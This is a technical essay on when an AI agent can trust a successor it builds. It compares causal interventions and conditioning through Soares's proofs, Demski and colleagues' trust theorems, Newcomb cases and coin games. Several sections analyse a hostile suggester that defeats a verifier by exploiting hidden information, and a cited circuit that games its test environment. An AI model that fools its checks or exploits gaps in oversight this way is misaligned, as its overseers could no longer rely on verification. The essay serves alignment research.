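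The fallback condition (3) requires the same freedom, because it concerns how well the successor would do if it used its fallback every time, which a successful successor won't. Fallenstein and Soares say that the parent should "counterfactually assume" the fallback action, whether or not the new policy would choose it. In their version of the proof, the parent has a function that gives an expected utility for every pair of observation and action, including pairs that never occur. The *do* operator lets Soares derive such a function from the causal graph.

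Allowing for hardware faults would supply the missing conditional values, but the parent would have to show that the faults were unrelated to the coin. Otherwise it would learn about games with faults rather than about the fallback action.

The do operator also doesn't require a probability for A'. A parent that conditions on the successor's action without knowing what the successor observed needs P(a' | s), the term for the successor's judgement, and under the Vingean principle it may have no good way to work this out. To calculate the effect of forcing an action after a given signal, the parent needs only the odds of the coin, the accuracy of the signal and the payouts. Even if the model includes a switch for the intervention, as in Pearl's *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013), the modeller can choose any prior for the switch that gives the relevant setting a nonzero probability,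 and the effect of the intervention will be the same.

This advantage is limited. A chess fan who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still say that some moves are more likely than others, and a parent can have similar rough probabilities for its successor's actions. The Vingean principle allows this. The do-operator still helps by giving each action a value that doesn't change when those probabilities turn out to be wrong.

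MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Fallenstein and Soares's survey of this research, makes the stronger claim that the usual framework of expected utility maximisation fails to reflect the Vingean principle. The coin game suggests why, since the parent has to know what the successor does after each signal to get the exact value of 31, but has to know only that the successor checks its proofs to get a lower bound of 20. The case for Soares's method therefore rests partly on proof and partly on the *do* operator, because a parent that used *do* alone would still have to predict the successor to get the exact value.

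With only a lower bound, the parent may be unable to tell which successor is better. Suppose it can choose between two successors, one worth 21 and the other 31, and can prove only that each is worth at least 20. Both pass, and the target theorem gives no reason to prefer the better one. MIRI also thinks it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defends such proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

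### When the program might not run

Soares gives Botworld as an example of an environment where a parent could prove condition (5). Botworld is a simulated grid in which robots run programs and can build other robots. Soares turns it into a causal graph with nodes for the squares, the robots, their inputs and each tick of their processors. A robot that knows the rules well enough can then prove that the program it writes for a new robot will control that robot at the next time step.

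Few environments are so reliable, so Soares gives a second version of the proof in which the installation can fail. It drops condition (5) and puts the risk of failure into the fallback condition. If "success" means that A' = π'(O') and "failure" means that it doesn't, the parent has to prove that

(13) Pₒₐ(failure) × Eₒₐ[U | failure] + Pₒₐ(success) × Eₒₐ[U | do(A' := f'(O'))] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := f(o))]

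The successor's fallback, discounted for the risk that the program won't run, must still be worth at least as much as the parent's.

This can rule out good successors. Suppose the installation fails 10% of the time, whatever the coin shows, and a failure yields 0. A successor whose fallback is to play safe then scores 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is below the 20 from the parent's fallback. The parent can't approve it this way, even though it would actually be worth 0.9 × 31 = 27.9. The parent could approve a successor whose fallback is to take the risky action after every signal, because 0.9 × 30 = 27. That successor would also be worth 27.9 if its suggester found a proof that playing safe is at least as good after a tails signal.

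The second proof also has a gap. It splits Eₒₐ[U] into the cases of failure and success. The success case gives Eₒₐ[U | success], which conditions on the program having run, but Soares writes Eₒₐ[U | do(A' := π'(O'))]. The two are equal in the example above because the failures are independent of the coin, but they can differ when failures depend on something that also affects the payout.

Suppose the successor's observation is the coin itself, and the installation fails in half of the rounds where the coin lands heads and never when it lands tails. The successor's fallback is its best policy, taking the risky action on heads and the safe one on tails, which would be worth 35 if the program always ran. A failure yields 0, and the parent's own fallback yields 25 for certain. Condition (13) holds, because 0.75 × 35 = 26.25, which is more than 25. But the successor gets 50 in a quarter of all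 rounds and 20 in half of them, for an average of 22.5, which is less than the 25 the parent would give up.

The original proof by Fallenstein and Soares handles this case correctly. They give one probability to a breakdown and a separate probability to each observation the successor makes without one, so heads without a breakdown has probability 0.25 and tails 0.5, which gives 22.5. Soares's next line also weights the observations by their probabilities given success, though his translation between the two proofs includes an expression that both conditions on A' and sets it. If the fallback condition used those weights too, the parent in this example would correctly reject the successor. It would intervene on the successor's action for each observation, but it would have to condition on the program having run to know how much weight to give each observation.

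## The case for conditioning on the successor's choice

The payouts in the coin game come from an argument against relying on forced values. In section 7 of their 2013 draft on tiling, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider an agent that may take an action only if it expects the action to pay more than $20. The action pays $50 if a fair coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. (The draft prints the expected payout as $25, but its figures give $30.) Like the agents in Soares's proof, this one has an untrusted suggester and a verifier. The suggester can see the coin and proposes the action only when the coin has landed tails.

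A verifier that uses E[U | do(A' = risky)] leaves the coin at even odds, calculates an expected value of $30 and approves the proposal. The agent then receives $10 every time it takes the action, because the suggester proposes nothing when the coin lands heads. The $30 figure is correct for a forced action, but the action here isn't forced. Conditioning gives E[U | A' = risky] = $10, so the proposal fails the verifier's test.

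The intervention's answer of 30 is too high here, though it was too low for the well-meaning successor that could see the coin. That successor's choice of the risky action meant that the coin had landed heads. Both times, the intervention leaves out P(a' | s), which describes how the successor uses its information.

### Why a proof survives new facts and an expectation may not

A hostile suggester can do much less harm to an agent that acts only on proofs that an action achieves its goal. Suppose the verifier has a valid proof that the risky action pays at least $10 however the coin lands. The suggester may know how the coin landed, but that knowledge cannot invalidate the proof, because adding premises to a valid argument never removes its conclusion (a property called monotonicity). The worst the suggester can do is withhold a good proposal, and then the agent falls back on its default.

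New evidence can raise or lower a probability. The probability of heads is 0.5 until someone learns that the coin landed tails, and for that person it is then 0. An agent that bets using the 0.5 probability can therefore be exploited by anyone who knows more and can decide when it gets to bet.

Soares's agents fall in between, because they act on proofs about expected utilities. "Forcing the risky action is worth 30" is a theorem about the coin game, and it remains a theorem after the coin lands tails, but by then the agent needs a different expectation. Even a flawless verifier cannot protect the agent if the proofs it checks are about the wrong expectation.

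Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own repair makes the successor observe every uncertain variable before it acts, so the suggester has nothing to exploit. This repair is very limiting, because their formalism can't give these variables prior probabilities. If it assigned a variable the value 0.7 in advance and a sensor later set it to 1, the agent could derive 0.7 = 1. A successor built this way also can't take a good gamble on a coin it can't see.

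### What the successor's observation has to include

Someone who prefers to intervene can reply that Soares never uses the unconditional 30, because his guarantee sets the action separately for each observation. If the suggester sees the coin, the coin belongs in O'. After tails, the risky action is worth 10 and the safe one 20, and the suggester has no proof to offer.

Soares makes the successor's action a function of O', so the back-door condition holds given O', and conditioning on the action has no advantage over intervening on it. I think this is a good reply, but it depends on O' containing everything the suggester reads.

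Suppose O' contains only the signal that is right 80% of the time, while the suggester can also see the coin without the parent knowing. The suggester again proposes the risky action only on tails. After a tails signal, the verifier values the risky action at 18 and rejects it, so the successor plays safe and gets 20. After a heads signal, the verifier values the risky action at 42 and will approve it. But the suggester proposes it only in the 20% of those rounds where the signal is wrong, when it yields 10. In the other 80%, the successor plays safe and gets 20. The successor therefore averages 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 after a heads signal and 19 over all rounds, which is below the minimum of 20 that the parent thought it had proved.

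This case doesn't contradict Soares's theorem, because the theorem's condition that A' = π'(O') fails here. The parent wrongly believed that the condition held. That mistake is easy to make about a component that nobody trusts or fully understands, since a clock, a leftover file or the temperature of a processor could all carry information about the coin.

The parent could protect itself by adding the suggester's proposal to O'. The successor's action is then a function of the signal and the proposal, so the condition holds again, and after a heads signal and a proposal to play risky, do(A' = risky) is worth 10. To arrive at that value, the parent has to work out what it can infer about the coin from the proposal. Conditioning on the successor's choice requires the same kind of inference, except that here it starts from the proposal, one node upstream of the choice. The parent also can no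 longer do without probabilities for the successor's behaviour.

Conditioning helps a parent only if it already has some suspicion of the suggester. A parent that believes the suggester's proposals are unrelated to the coin calculates an expected value of 30 for the risky action by either method. Suppose instead that it gives probability q to a hostile suggester, which proposes the risky action only on tails, and 1 − q to a helpful one, which proposes it only on heads. Conditioning on the successor taking the risky action then gives an expected value of 10q + 50(1 − q), which drops below 20 once q exceeds 75%, while intervening still gives 30.

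### Trust without a causal graph

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) presents a theory of successors without a causal graph or do-operator. In this theory, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different moments, in which case a single policy covers both.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An ordinary agent updates its beliefs on what it observes and then picks the best action. A UDT agent keeps its original probabilities and uses them to evaluate being an agent that responds to a given observation with a given action.

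Counterfactual mugging shows why this matters for trust. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. But an agent that has updated on heads sees only a $10 loss and refuses. A parent that foresaw the offer would want to rewrite that successor. A successor that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays, so the parent has no reason to rewrite it.

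Demski and colleagues call a pair of an observation and a response a policy-point. I'll write o ↦ a for the policy-point "respond to o with a". In the simplest version of UDT, the agent that observes o picks the action a that maximises

E[U | o ↦ a]

using the probabilities it started with. The condition is a sentence in the agent's own reasoning that means roughly "I do a in this situation". It isn't a contradiction or a triviality as long as the agent doesn't yet know what it will do.

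Conditioning on a policy-point differs from conditioning on an action. In the game with the 80% signal, learning that the successor took the risky action was worth 42, because the signal must have been heads. If the parent learns only that the successor responds to heads with the risky action, it doesn't learn which signal arrived. If the successor also plays safe after tails, the policy-point is worth 31, the same as building that successor. So a parent that conditions on policy-points avoids the mistake of judging the risky action by a log in which the successor took it only after heads.

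### Forcing an action and finding it taken anyway

In this theory, a self-modifying action forces the policy to contain certain policy-points. For example, a robot might rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron so that it responds to a heads signal with the risky action. Every such action m has a harmless version m̂ that looks the same from outside, in which the robot only pretends to solder and leaves its circuits unchanged.

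Suppose m forces the response f to a later observation o'. Fine-Grained Fairness is the assumption that

E[U | o ↦ m] = E[U | o ↦ m̂, o' ↦ f]

The theory assumes that forcing the later response is worth as much as pretending to force it and having the later self respond that way anyway. The first is a real act of hard-wiring, while the second conditions on a free choice. The assumption therefore plays the role that the back-door condition plays in a causal graph, restricting the theory to problems where the two have equal value.

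Demski and colleagues defend conditioning on the successor's choice as a matter of fairness. A problem may fairly punish an agent for walking east, because it could walk elsewhere, but not for being written in C++. An environment that rewarded soldering for its own sake would make any agent want to solder, and no theorem about trust could hold there.

The suggester in the coin case violates the assumption if we leave the coin out of the observation. Forcing the risky action is then worth 30, while learning that the successor chose it unforced is worth 10. Demski and colleagues avoid this in *Understanding Trust* by counting memory and other lasting internal state as part of the observation. If we also count what the suggester sees, "respond to tails with risky" is equally bad whether it is forced or chosen. The coin case looked like a decisive argument for conditioning, but Soares's proof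 also needs O' to be complete in this way, so the case doesn't favour *Understanding Trust* over his proof.

The theory still relies partly on causal knowledge. Each self-modifying action comes with a list of the policy-points it changes, and the parent would need to know what soldering does to circuits to make that list. The description of each problem also has to rule out loops and actions that alter the past. Demski and colleagues say in a footnote that they avoided explicit causality to stay close to the spirit of UDT, but that they aren't convinced they have handled this in the best way. One awkward result is that every self-modification has to be certain to work, whereas Soares tries to allow for installations that fail.

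### The five assumptions

The paper has two simpler theorems before the important one, Theorem 3. In the first, an agent that picks its whole policy in one calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself in a fair problem. This is unsurprising because its later self has no decisions left to make, so the agent doesn't need to trust it. In the second, the agent picks one response at a time, but the theorem assumes outright that these responses fit together well. Theorem 3 is an attempt to derive trust from what the agent knows about its own decision procedure, and it needs five assumptions.

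- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action forces exactly one policy-point, which belongs to a different observation, and the forced response isn't itself self-modifying.
- Fine-Grained Fairness, as above.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: consider the best pair of responses, one to o and one to o'. If the parent supposes that the successor will take its half of that pair, without knowing which action this is, it still expects at least what the best pair is worth.
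- Action Coordination: the parent is certain that the response the successor would pick by its own calculation is also the successor's half of the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the parent is certain that the successor will take whatever response that calculation yields.

The theorem assumes Action Coordination because this kind of agent can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets the press, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks the other press will be red with probability r, pressing red has an expected value of $5r and pressing green $10(1 − r), so it presses red whenever r is above two thirds. If it expects its later self to press red, it can get only $5 without modifying that later self, but it would get $10 by pressing green and making its later self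 press green too. A parent has good reason to modify such a successor, so the theorem has to exclude these cases.

### The proof of Theorem 3

Let m be any self-modifying action the parent could take after observing o, and suppose m forces the response f to o'. An action is ordinary if it isn't self-modifying.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth E[U | o ↦ m̂, o' ↦ f].
2. Since m̂ is an ordinary action, this is at most the value of the best ordinary action combined with o' ↦ f.
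3. Since f is only one possible response to o', that is at most the value of the best pair, which is the maximum over a and a' of E[U | o ↦ a, o' ↦ a'], where a is ordinary.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the parent can expect at least this much from its best ordinary action if it supposes only that the successor takes its half of the best pair, whatever that turns out to be.
5. By Action Coordination, that half is certain to be the response the successor would pick for itself, so the parent can suppose this instead.
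6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the parent is already certain that the successor takes the response it picks for itself. The supposition adds nothing, and the parent can drop it.

What remains is

E[U | o ↦ m] ≤ max over ordinary a of E[U | o ↦ a]

so the parent never strictly prefers to modify its successor.

In the coin game, let o' be the heads signal and suppose the successor plays safe after tails. The best response to heads is to play risky, which makes the game worth 31, compared with 20 for playing safe. A parent that hard-codes the risky response gets 31. If it leaves the successor alone, it also expects 31 because it knows the successor will maximise, so it has no reason to intervene. The parent doesn't need to know that the successor will play risky, so Demski and colleagues count the result as Vingean.

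This proof has no Löbian obstacle. According to the paper, Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. I think this advantage comes from using probabilities rather than from conditioning, since an agent could have uncertain beliefs about its successor and still evaluate actions with *do*.

### How much the parent has to know

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches, and they are most doubtful about Faith in Joint Argmax. It requires the parent to know exactly how good its successor's response will be, or else overestimate it, even if the parent doesn't know which response the successor will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

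Suppose the parent in the coin game has worked out that playing risky after heads makes the game worth 31, but not yet that this is the best response, and it expects only 27 from "whatever the successor finds best". It then prefers to hard-code the risky response, even though the successor would have chosen it anyway, because it has a definite figure for that action and only a vague estimate for the successor's judgement. Most parents of a cleverer successor would be in this position. Soares requires less of the parent here, which only has to show that the successor does at least as well as a fallback.

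*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and unreviewed follow-up from 2026, weakens the assumption. It lets the parent undervalue the successor's best response by some amount ε and shows that this error doesn't grow in the rest of the proof, so the parent's preference for modifying its successor is at most ε. In the example, ε is 4, and the preference for soldering is 31 − 27 = 4. The follow-up also argues that if the parent faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results, the average error shrinks to zero, and so does the average preference. The bound for a single decision is easy to check by hand. The learning results are longer and rest on further conditions, and I'd want a reviewer to check them before I relied on them.

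The proof also nests expectations inside expectations, so the parent has to assign probabilities to its own later probabilities. Demski and colleagues say that a framework for this exists but isn't computationally feasible. Theorem 3 uses a single set of probabilities for parent and successor. This suits the usual picture in Demski's project description, *Seeking Collaborators*, where the two are one agent at different times. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a successor that learns separately would have its own probabilities, and part of the argument would need rewriting. The ferry's dawn program may well be such a successor.

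### When a better action looks worse

The main objection to conditioning is that it can bring in a correlation that the parent does not control. *Tiling Without Omniscience* gives a small example while explaining one of its assumptions. The parent can do X or Y, and the successor can do L or R. The parent is certain that the successor will do R if the parent does X, and L if the parent does Y.

| | Successor does L | Successor does R | Value by conditioning |
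|---|---|---|---|
| Parent does X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Parent does Y | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

X is better than Y by 0.1 whatever the successor does. Conditioning still ranks Y far above X, because the successor's response varies with the action.

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If the successor does L with probability p when the parent does X, and with probability q when it does Y, then X is worth 0.2 + 0.7p and Y is worth 0.1 + 0.7q. Y is the better choice when q exceeds p by more than one seventh, or about 14 percentage points.

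Correlation can't change which of two actions ranks higher if one action's worst result is better than the other's best. In another of the follow-up's examples, one action yields 0.9 or 0.8 and the other 0.7 or 0.6. The correlation there lowers the first action's score to 0.83, but the second scores only 0.66.

If X causes the successor to do R, there is no dispute. A parent that sets its own action with *do* keeps every arrow leading out of that action, so it also gets 0.2 for X and chooses Y. The dispute is about correlations that have another source, such as a faulty library that both programs use. On days when the fault is active, the parent tends to do X and the successor does R. Choosing Y doesn't change whether the fault is active. On faulty days the parent would get 0.1 from Y instead of 0.2 from X, and on other days 0.8 instead of 0.9. Pearl's advice to ignore what an act reveals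 about the motives behind it would lead the parent to choose X, and here that advice seems plainly right.

### The evidentialist's reply

An evidentialist can agree about the faulty library and still defend conditioning. The correlation between X and the fault comes from parents whose choices the fault influenced. The fault does not influence the choice of a parent that decides by comparing the numbers in the table. Once the parent conditions on how it is deciding, doing X is no longer a sign of the fault, p and q become equal, and conditioning recommends X too. On this view, the parent's decision rule was fine, but it had failed to condition on everything it knew.

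If the parent and the successor run the same code, however, the reasoning that leads the parent to X may also lead the successor to R, and conditioning on further facts about the parent's motives will not remove the correlation between their choices. Parents that do X end up with 0.2 and parents that do Y end up with 0.8, even though X is better than Y whichever choice the successor makes.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A reliable predictor leaves $1,000 in a clear box and puts $1 million in an opaque one only if it expects the agent to take the opaque box alone. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the predictor has done, yet agents that take both generally leave with only $1,000. Demski and colleagues point out that if a causal agent could rewrite its later self before the prediction, it would make that self take only the opaque box, because the rewrite would cause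 the predictor to put the million there. By the standards of causal decision theory, then, a parent shouldn't want a causal successor, which is a problem for a method meant to determine when a parent should trust an agent like itself.

Evidential decision theory does no better than causal decision theory in counterfactual mugging, where both refuse to pay once the coin has landed heads. The UDT agent is trustworthy in that case because it doesn't update, and conditioning alone wouldn't be enough. But not updating makes it harder to correct a false correlation. The evidentialist told the parent with the faulty library to take more of its knowledge into account, while a UDT agent is meant to keep using the beliefs it started with. Demski and colleagues concede that those beliefs may be almost arbitrary for an agent with limited time to think. They would like such an agent to behave as if it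 had updated wherever that is advantageous, but they haven't yet found a way to guarantee it.

A parent may also never discover that a correlation is false. If it believes X goes with R, it will do Y every time, get its 0.8, and never see what the successor does after X. *Tiling Without Omniscience* proposes that the agent commit to keep trying every pair of actions, though less and less often. This never requires an irreversible rewrite, because under Fine-Grained Fairness the agent can learn a rewrite's value by pretending to make it and then acting as the rewrite would have forced it to.

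Exploration can break proofs of this kind. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* notes that one step of an earlier argument relies on the successor always taking the best action, so the step fails if the successor sometimes explores. The follow-up avoids this by letting exploration become so rare that the average loss from it vanishes.

An agent that tries each pair of actions on a schedule is running an experiment. It sets both actions regardless of its usual reasons for them, which is close to what the *do* operator represents. So the evidentialist's best remedy for a false correlation is to intervene, but a parent that can build only one successor can't run this experiment.

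## The case for intervening on the successor's program instead

Forcing the ferry to sail and learning that it sailed both concern one action on one morning. The parent normally chooses the program, not that action, so on this view it should intervene on π' rather than on A'.

If p is a particular program, do(π' = p) deletes the factor P(π' | A) and leaves

P(S) · P(A) · P(O' | S) · P(B' | O') · P(A' | B', π' = p) · P(U | S, A')

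Intervening on the successor's program keeps the arrow from its belief to its action, so a storm can still keep the boat in port through its effect on the barometer.

In the coin game, the successor has two possible observations and two actions, which allows four programs that don't use chance:

| Program | Successor sees the coin | Successor gets the 80% signal |
|---|---|---|
| Risky on heads, safe on tails | 35 | 31 |
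| Always risky | 30 | 30 |
| Always safe | 20 | 20 |
| Safe on heads, risky on tails | 15 | 19 |

The same calculation now gives both the 35 for an informed successor and the 30 for a forced action. The top row is the program "Choose the better action", and hard-wiring means installing one of the two programs that ignore what the successor sees.

In this game, do(π' = p) gives the same answers as the conditional action in Soares's proof, do(A' := p(O')), because the program affects the payout only through the action. But a program can have other effects. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, mention an agent that might overheat because some actions take more computation than others. Suppose looking under the cup and working out the better action loses 6 points to heat and delay, while running "always risky" loses none. The informed program is then worth 29,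 less than the 30 from hard-wiring. A parent that only set the action would miss this, since setting A' doesn't change which program is running.

### Three places to cut

Most of the argument about where to intervene has concerned an agent weighing its own options. Such an agent could set its physical action, the circuitry that turns its inputs into actions, or the output of the abstract algorithm that the circuitry carries out. Extending this list to a successor makes the circuitry a more natural choice, because a parent decides what code its successor will run, whereas an agent in the middle of a decision can't rewire itself by imagining different circuits.

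In Newcomb's problem, intervening on the successor's decision favors a different action from intervening on its program. Suppose the predictor reads the program tonight, fills the boxes and is right 99% of the time. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw the problem with a decision rule that influences both the decision and the prediction. Setting the decision cuts it off from the rule, so the prediction stays the same and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. Setting the rule also changes the prediction, so a program that takes only the opaque box has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for one that takes both.

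Conditioning on the successor's choice also favours taking the opaque box alone, because the choice is evidence about the rule. It no longer does so if both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the successor to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. Once the successor sees the million, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, whether the parent intervenes on the action or conditions on it. But a successor that would take both will rarely see the million. The formulas in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) give $990,010 for a program that leaves the $1,000 only when it sees the million, and $11,000 for one that always takes both. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this to evaluating the rule before updating on the observation.

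The guarantee in Soares's proof would let a successor take both boxes here, because it compares actions only after the successor has seen the money. The parent could still notice the problem, since the fallback condition assigns a full box the low probability it has under a program that takes both boxes.

### A node for every rule

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives every ordinary variable a second node, called a mechanism node, whose value is the rule for how the variable depends on its direct causes. In the ferry graph, π' is the mechanism node of A'. The barometer reading could also have one, for the barometer's accuracy. Arrows can also run between mechanism nodes when one rule depends on another.

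Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time by going right. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it starts going left and still succeeds 70% of the time. If someone puts the cheese on the left for a single trial, the mouse goes right as usual and finds it only by slipping, 25% of the time. The lasting change is an intervention on a mechanism node, and the single-trial change is an intervention on an ordinary variable.

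In the ferry example, do(A' = sail) overrides the successor's rule for one morning without changing it, while do(π' = "always sail") replaces it. Kenton and colleagues add in a footnote that setting a variable can also be seen as changing its mechanism in a way that affects only that variable and no other mechanism. So forcing the boat to sail is like installing "always sail" in a world where nothing else responds to the program.

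"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently, which gives some support to intervening on the successor's program. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. The paper therefore counts the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, if sailing became more dangerous, a successor with a fixed program would follow its old rule, and only the parent could have written a better one. The argument is weaker for a successor that can revise its own code after the parent has gone.

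### Who knows about the change

Suppose a fishing skipper has no barometer and sails only when she sees the ferry leave. She gains 10 from fishing on a calm day, loses 100 in a storm and gets 0 if she stays in port. The ferry's program is "Sail unless the needle reads low", so in every 100 mornings the ferry leaves on 72 calm ones and 2 stormy ones. She averages (72 × 10 − 2 × 100) / 100 = 5.2 a morning by following the ferry.

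Now the parent forces the ferry to sail every morning, so its departure no longer carries information about the weather. If nobody tells the skipper, she keeps following the ferry and averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If she knows, she stays in port and gets 0. A parent that cares about the skipper can't evaluate "the ferry always sails" without knowing whether she will find out.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call an intervention pre-policy if agents can adapt their policies to it, and post-policy if they can't. In a graph with mechanism nodes, a pre-policy change to the ferry changes π', which has an arrow to the skipper's rule. A post-policy change sets A' and leaves her rule unchanged.

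This distinction assumes that either everyone or nobody can adapt. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, allow each agent to know about some interventions and not others. Before applying a change, their algorithm fixes the policies of agents who won't see it. Suppose only one of two skippers hears about the override. The parent fixes the uninformed skipper's rule, forces the ferry to sail and then lets the informed skipper choose. The uninformed skipper averages −12 and the informed one gets 0.

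A parent that intervenes on its successor's program still has to consider who will learn of the change. If it secretly installs "always sail", the skipper does just as badly as if the parent had forced the action.

An announced program can yield more than the same action taken without warning. Mishra and colleagues use a game in which a leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R. T gives the leader more than B whatever the follower does, so without a commitment the leader plays T, the follower plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to B in advance, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3.

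Suppose the successor is the leader. If the parent sets A' = B and holds the follower at L, it calculates a payoff below 2 and concludes that B is a mistake. If it instead evaluates the program "always B", with the follower watching the installation, it calculates a payoff of 3. The hard-wired program is better here because the follower can see it.

### Two runs of one program

Other machines may also run the successor's program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents that can't communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

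Intervening on one agent's action leaves the other agent's action unchanged. If the other agent cooperates with probability c, cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 2c + 1, so defecting looks better whatever c is. But both agents run the same code on the same input, so c can't stay fixed while the first agent's choice varies. A parent that writes the code for both should intervene on the program, which causes both actions. Since both agents run it, a program that cooperates is worth 2 and one that defects is worth 1.

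The answer of 2c + 1 is right for a different act, in which the parent changes one machine's code after the copying and leaves the other alone. If the parent can do that, it should make the machine it changes defect.

The timing matters just as much when the successor is the parent's later self. Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal agent that can rewrite itself at time 1. At time 2 someone copies it, at time 3 each copy can rewrite itself, and at time 4 the copies play. At time 1, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the rewrite will reach both copies. If it misses that chance, each copy declines to rewrite itself at time 3, because the change would affect only that copy. The agent has the same goals and intervenes on its own program at both times, yet it makes opposite choices.

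### Intervening on a function's output

At time 3, neither copy can physically change the other, but their reasoning will still reach the same result. Functional decision theory (FDT) accounts for this by treating a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two copies to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both must show 7336 when they add 6288 and 1048. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. An FDT agent takes into account connections like the shared sum and ignores those like the shared color, whereas an agent that conditions on its action may count both.

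In simplified notation, let F(x) be the output of the agent's decision function when it observes x. The agent picks the action a that maximises

E[U | do(F(x) = a)]

This differs from causal decision theory in two ways. The agent intervenes on a mathematical fact instead of a physical movement, and a new observation changes which output it intervenes on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing the output changes both copies' actions, so the agent cooperates.

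The copy doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is better as long as the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time.

MacDermott and colleagues express FDT as an intervention on the decision rule, which looks much like the program cut. The two differ in what the rule affects. If changing the rule means changing the compiled code on one machine, only that machine's action changes, but if it means changing how the source code compiles everywhere, the other machine's action changes too. MacDermott and colleagues call the first notion of causality physical and the second logical.

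Yudkowsky and Soares reject the question "What if I used a different decision function?" for an agent's own choice. A predictor is modelling the function the agent has, so the agent would also have to imagine the predictor modelling the new one. A parent avoids this difficulty if it installs the new function in its successor before the predictor examines the successor, unless the predictor has studied the parent.

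Soares and Fallenstein call one example of this retro blackmail. A researcher obtains an agent's original code. The agent can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release a virus. The virus would cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if confident the agent will pay.

An agent that intervenes physically on its successor's program treats the researcher's forecast as fixed, because the forecast is based on the old code. If the researcher releases the virus with probability v, a program that pays has an expected loss of $100 million × v, and one that refuses has an expected loss of $150 million × v. The agent therefore leaves itself willing to pay, and the researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent instead treats its choice of program as the output of the algorithm the researcher is studying,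 choosing a program that refuses means the researcher expects a refusal and never releases the virus. Intervening on the successor's program, π', is therefore not enough in this case, and the agent has to intervene on its own algorithm.

That is a good argument for FDT in principle, but nobody has a general method for drawing the graph it needs. The parent would have to recognise its own algorithm in another programming language or in obfuscated code, and know how its choice bears on algorithms that merely resemble its own. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The parent also has to suppose that a fixed function returns something it doesn't return, which raises a separate dispute about impossible worlds. A parent that is only choosing which file to install can avoid both problems, provided nobody has predicted its choice.

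### What the parent can control and calculate

Strictly speaking, the parent doesn't control the program either. In the earlier example where the installation fails 10% of the time, do(π' = p) still gives 31 for the program that follows the 80% signal, although the parent can expect only 27.9. The parent can avoid this error by setting its own action A and using the model to compute which program results. This keeps every arrow leading out of π', so the skipper, the predictor and the second machine still respond to the program. Intervening on π' directly is a shortcut that works when the installation is reliable.

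A more serious objection is that the parent may be unable to work out what a program will do. If the successor is cleverer than the parent, the parent may have no way to specify P(A' | B', π' = p), which it doesn't need if it sets the action.

The parent sometimes needs only a partial description of the program, as in Soares's proof. When the program affects the outcome only through the action, a lower bound on the value of do(A' := π'(O')) is also a lower bound on the value of installing π'. Intervening on the program then defines the value the parent wants, and intervening on the action helps prove a lower bound on it.

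The parent could also run the program instead of predicting each of the successor's choices. If the successor sees the coin and chooses well, its payout is 50 half the time and 20 the other half. The average of 100 simulated rounds would then have a standard error of 1.5, which is usually small enough to tell a true average of 35 from one of 30.

But the simulation has to include whatever the successor will be able to use. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm was meant to evolve an oscillating circuit. Instead, it used the tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. On a simulated board, it would have evolved an ordinary oscillator, and the test would not have revealed the radio.

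## Whether impossible worlds make the intervention meaningless

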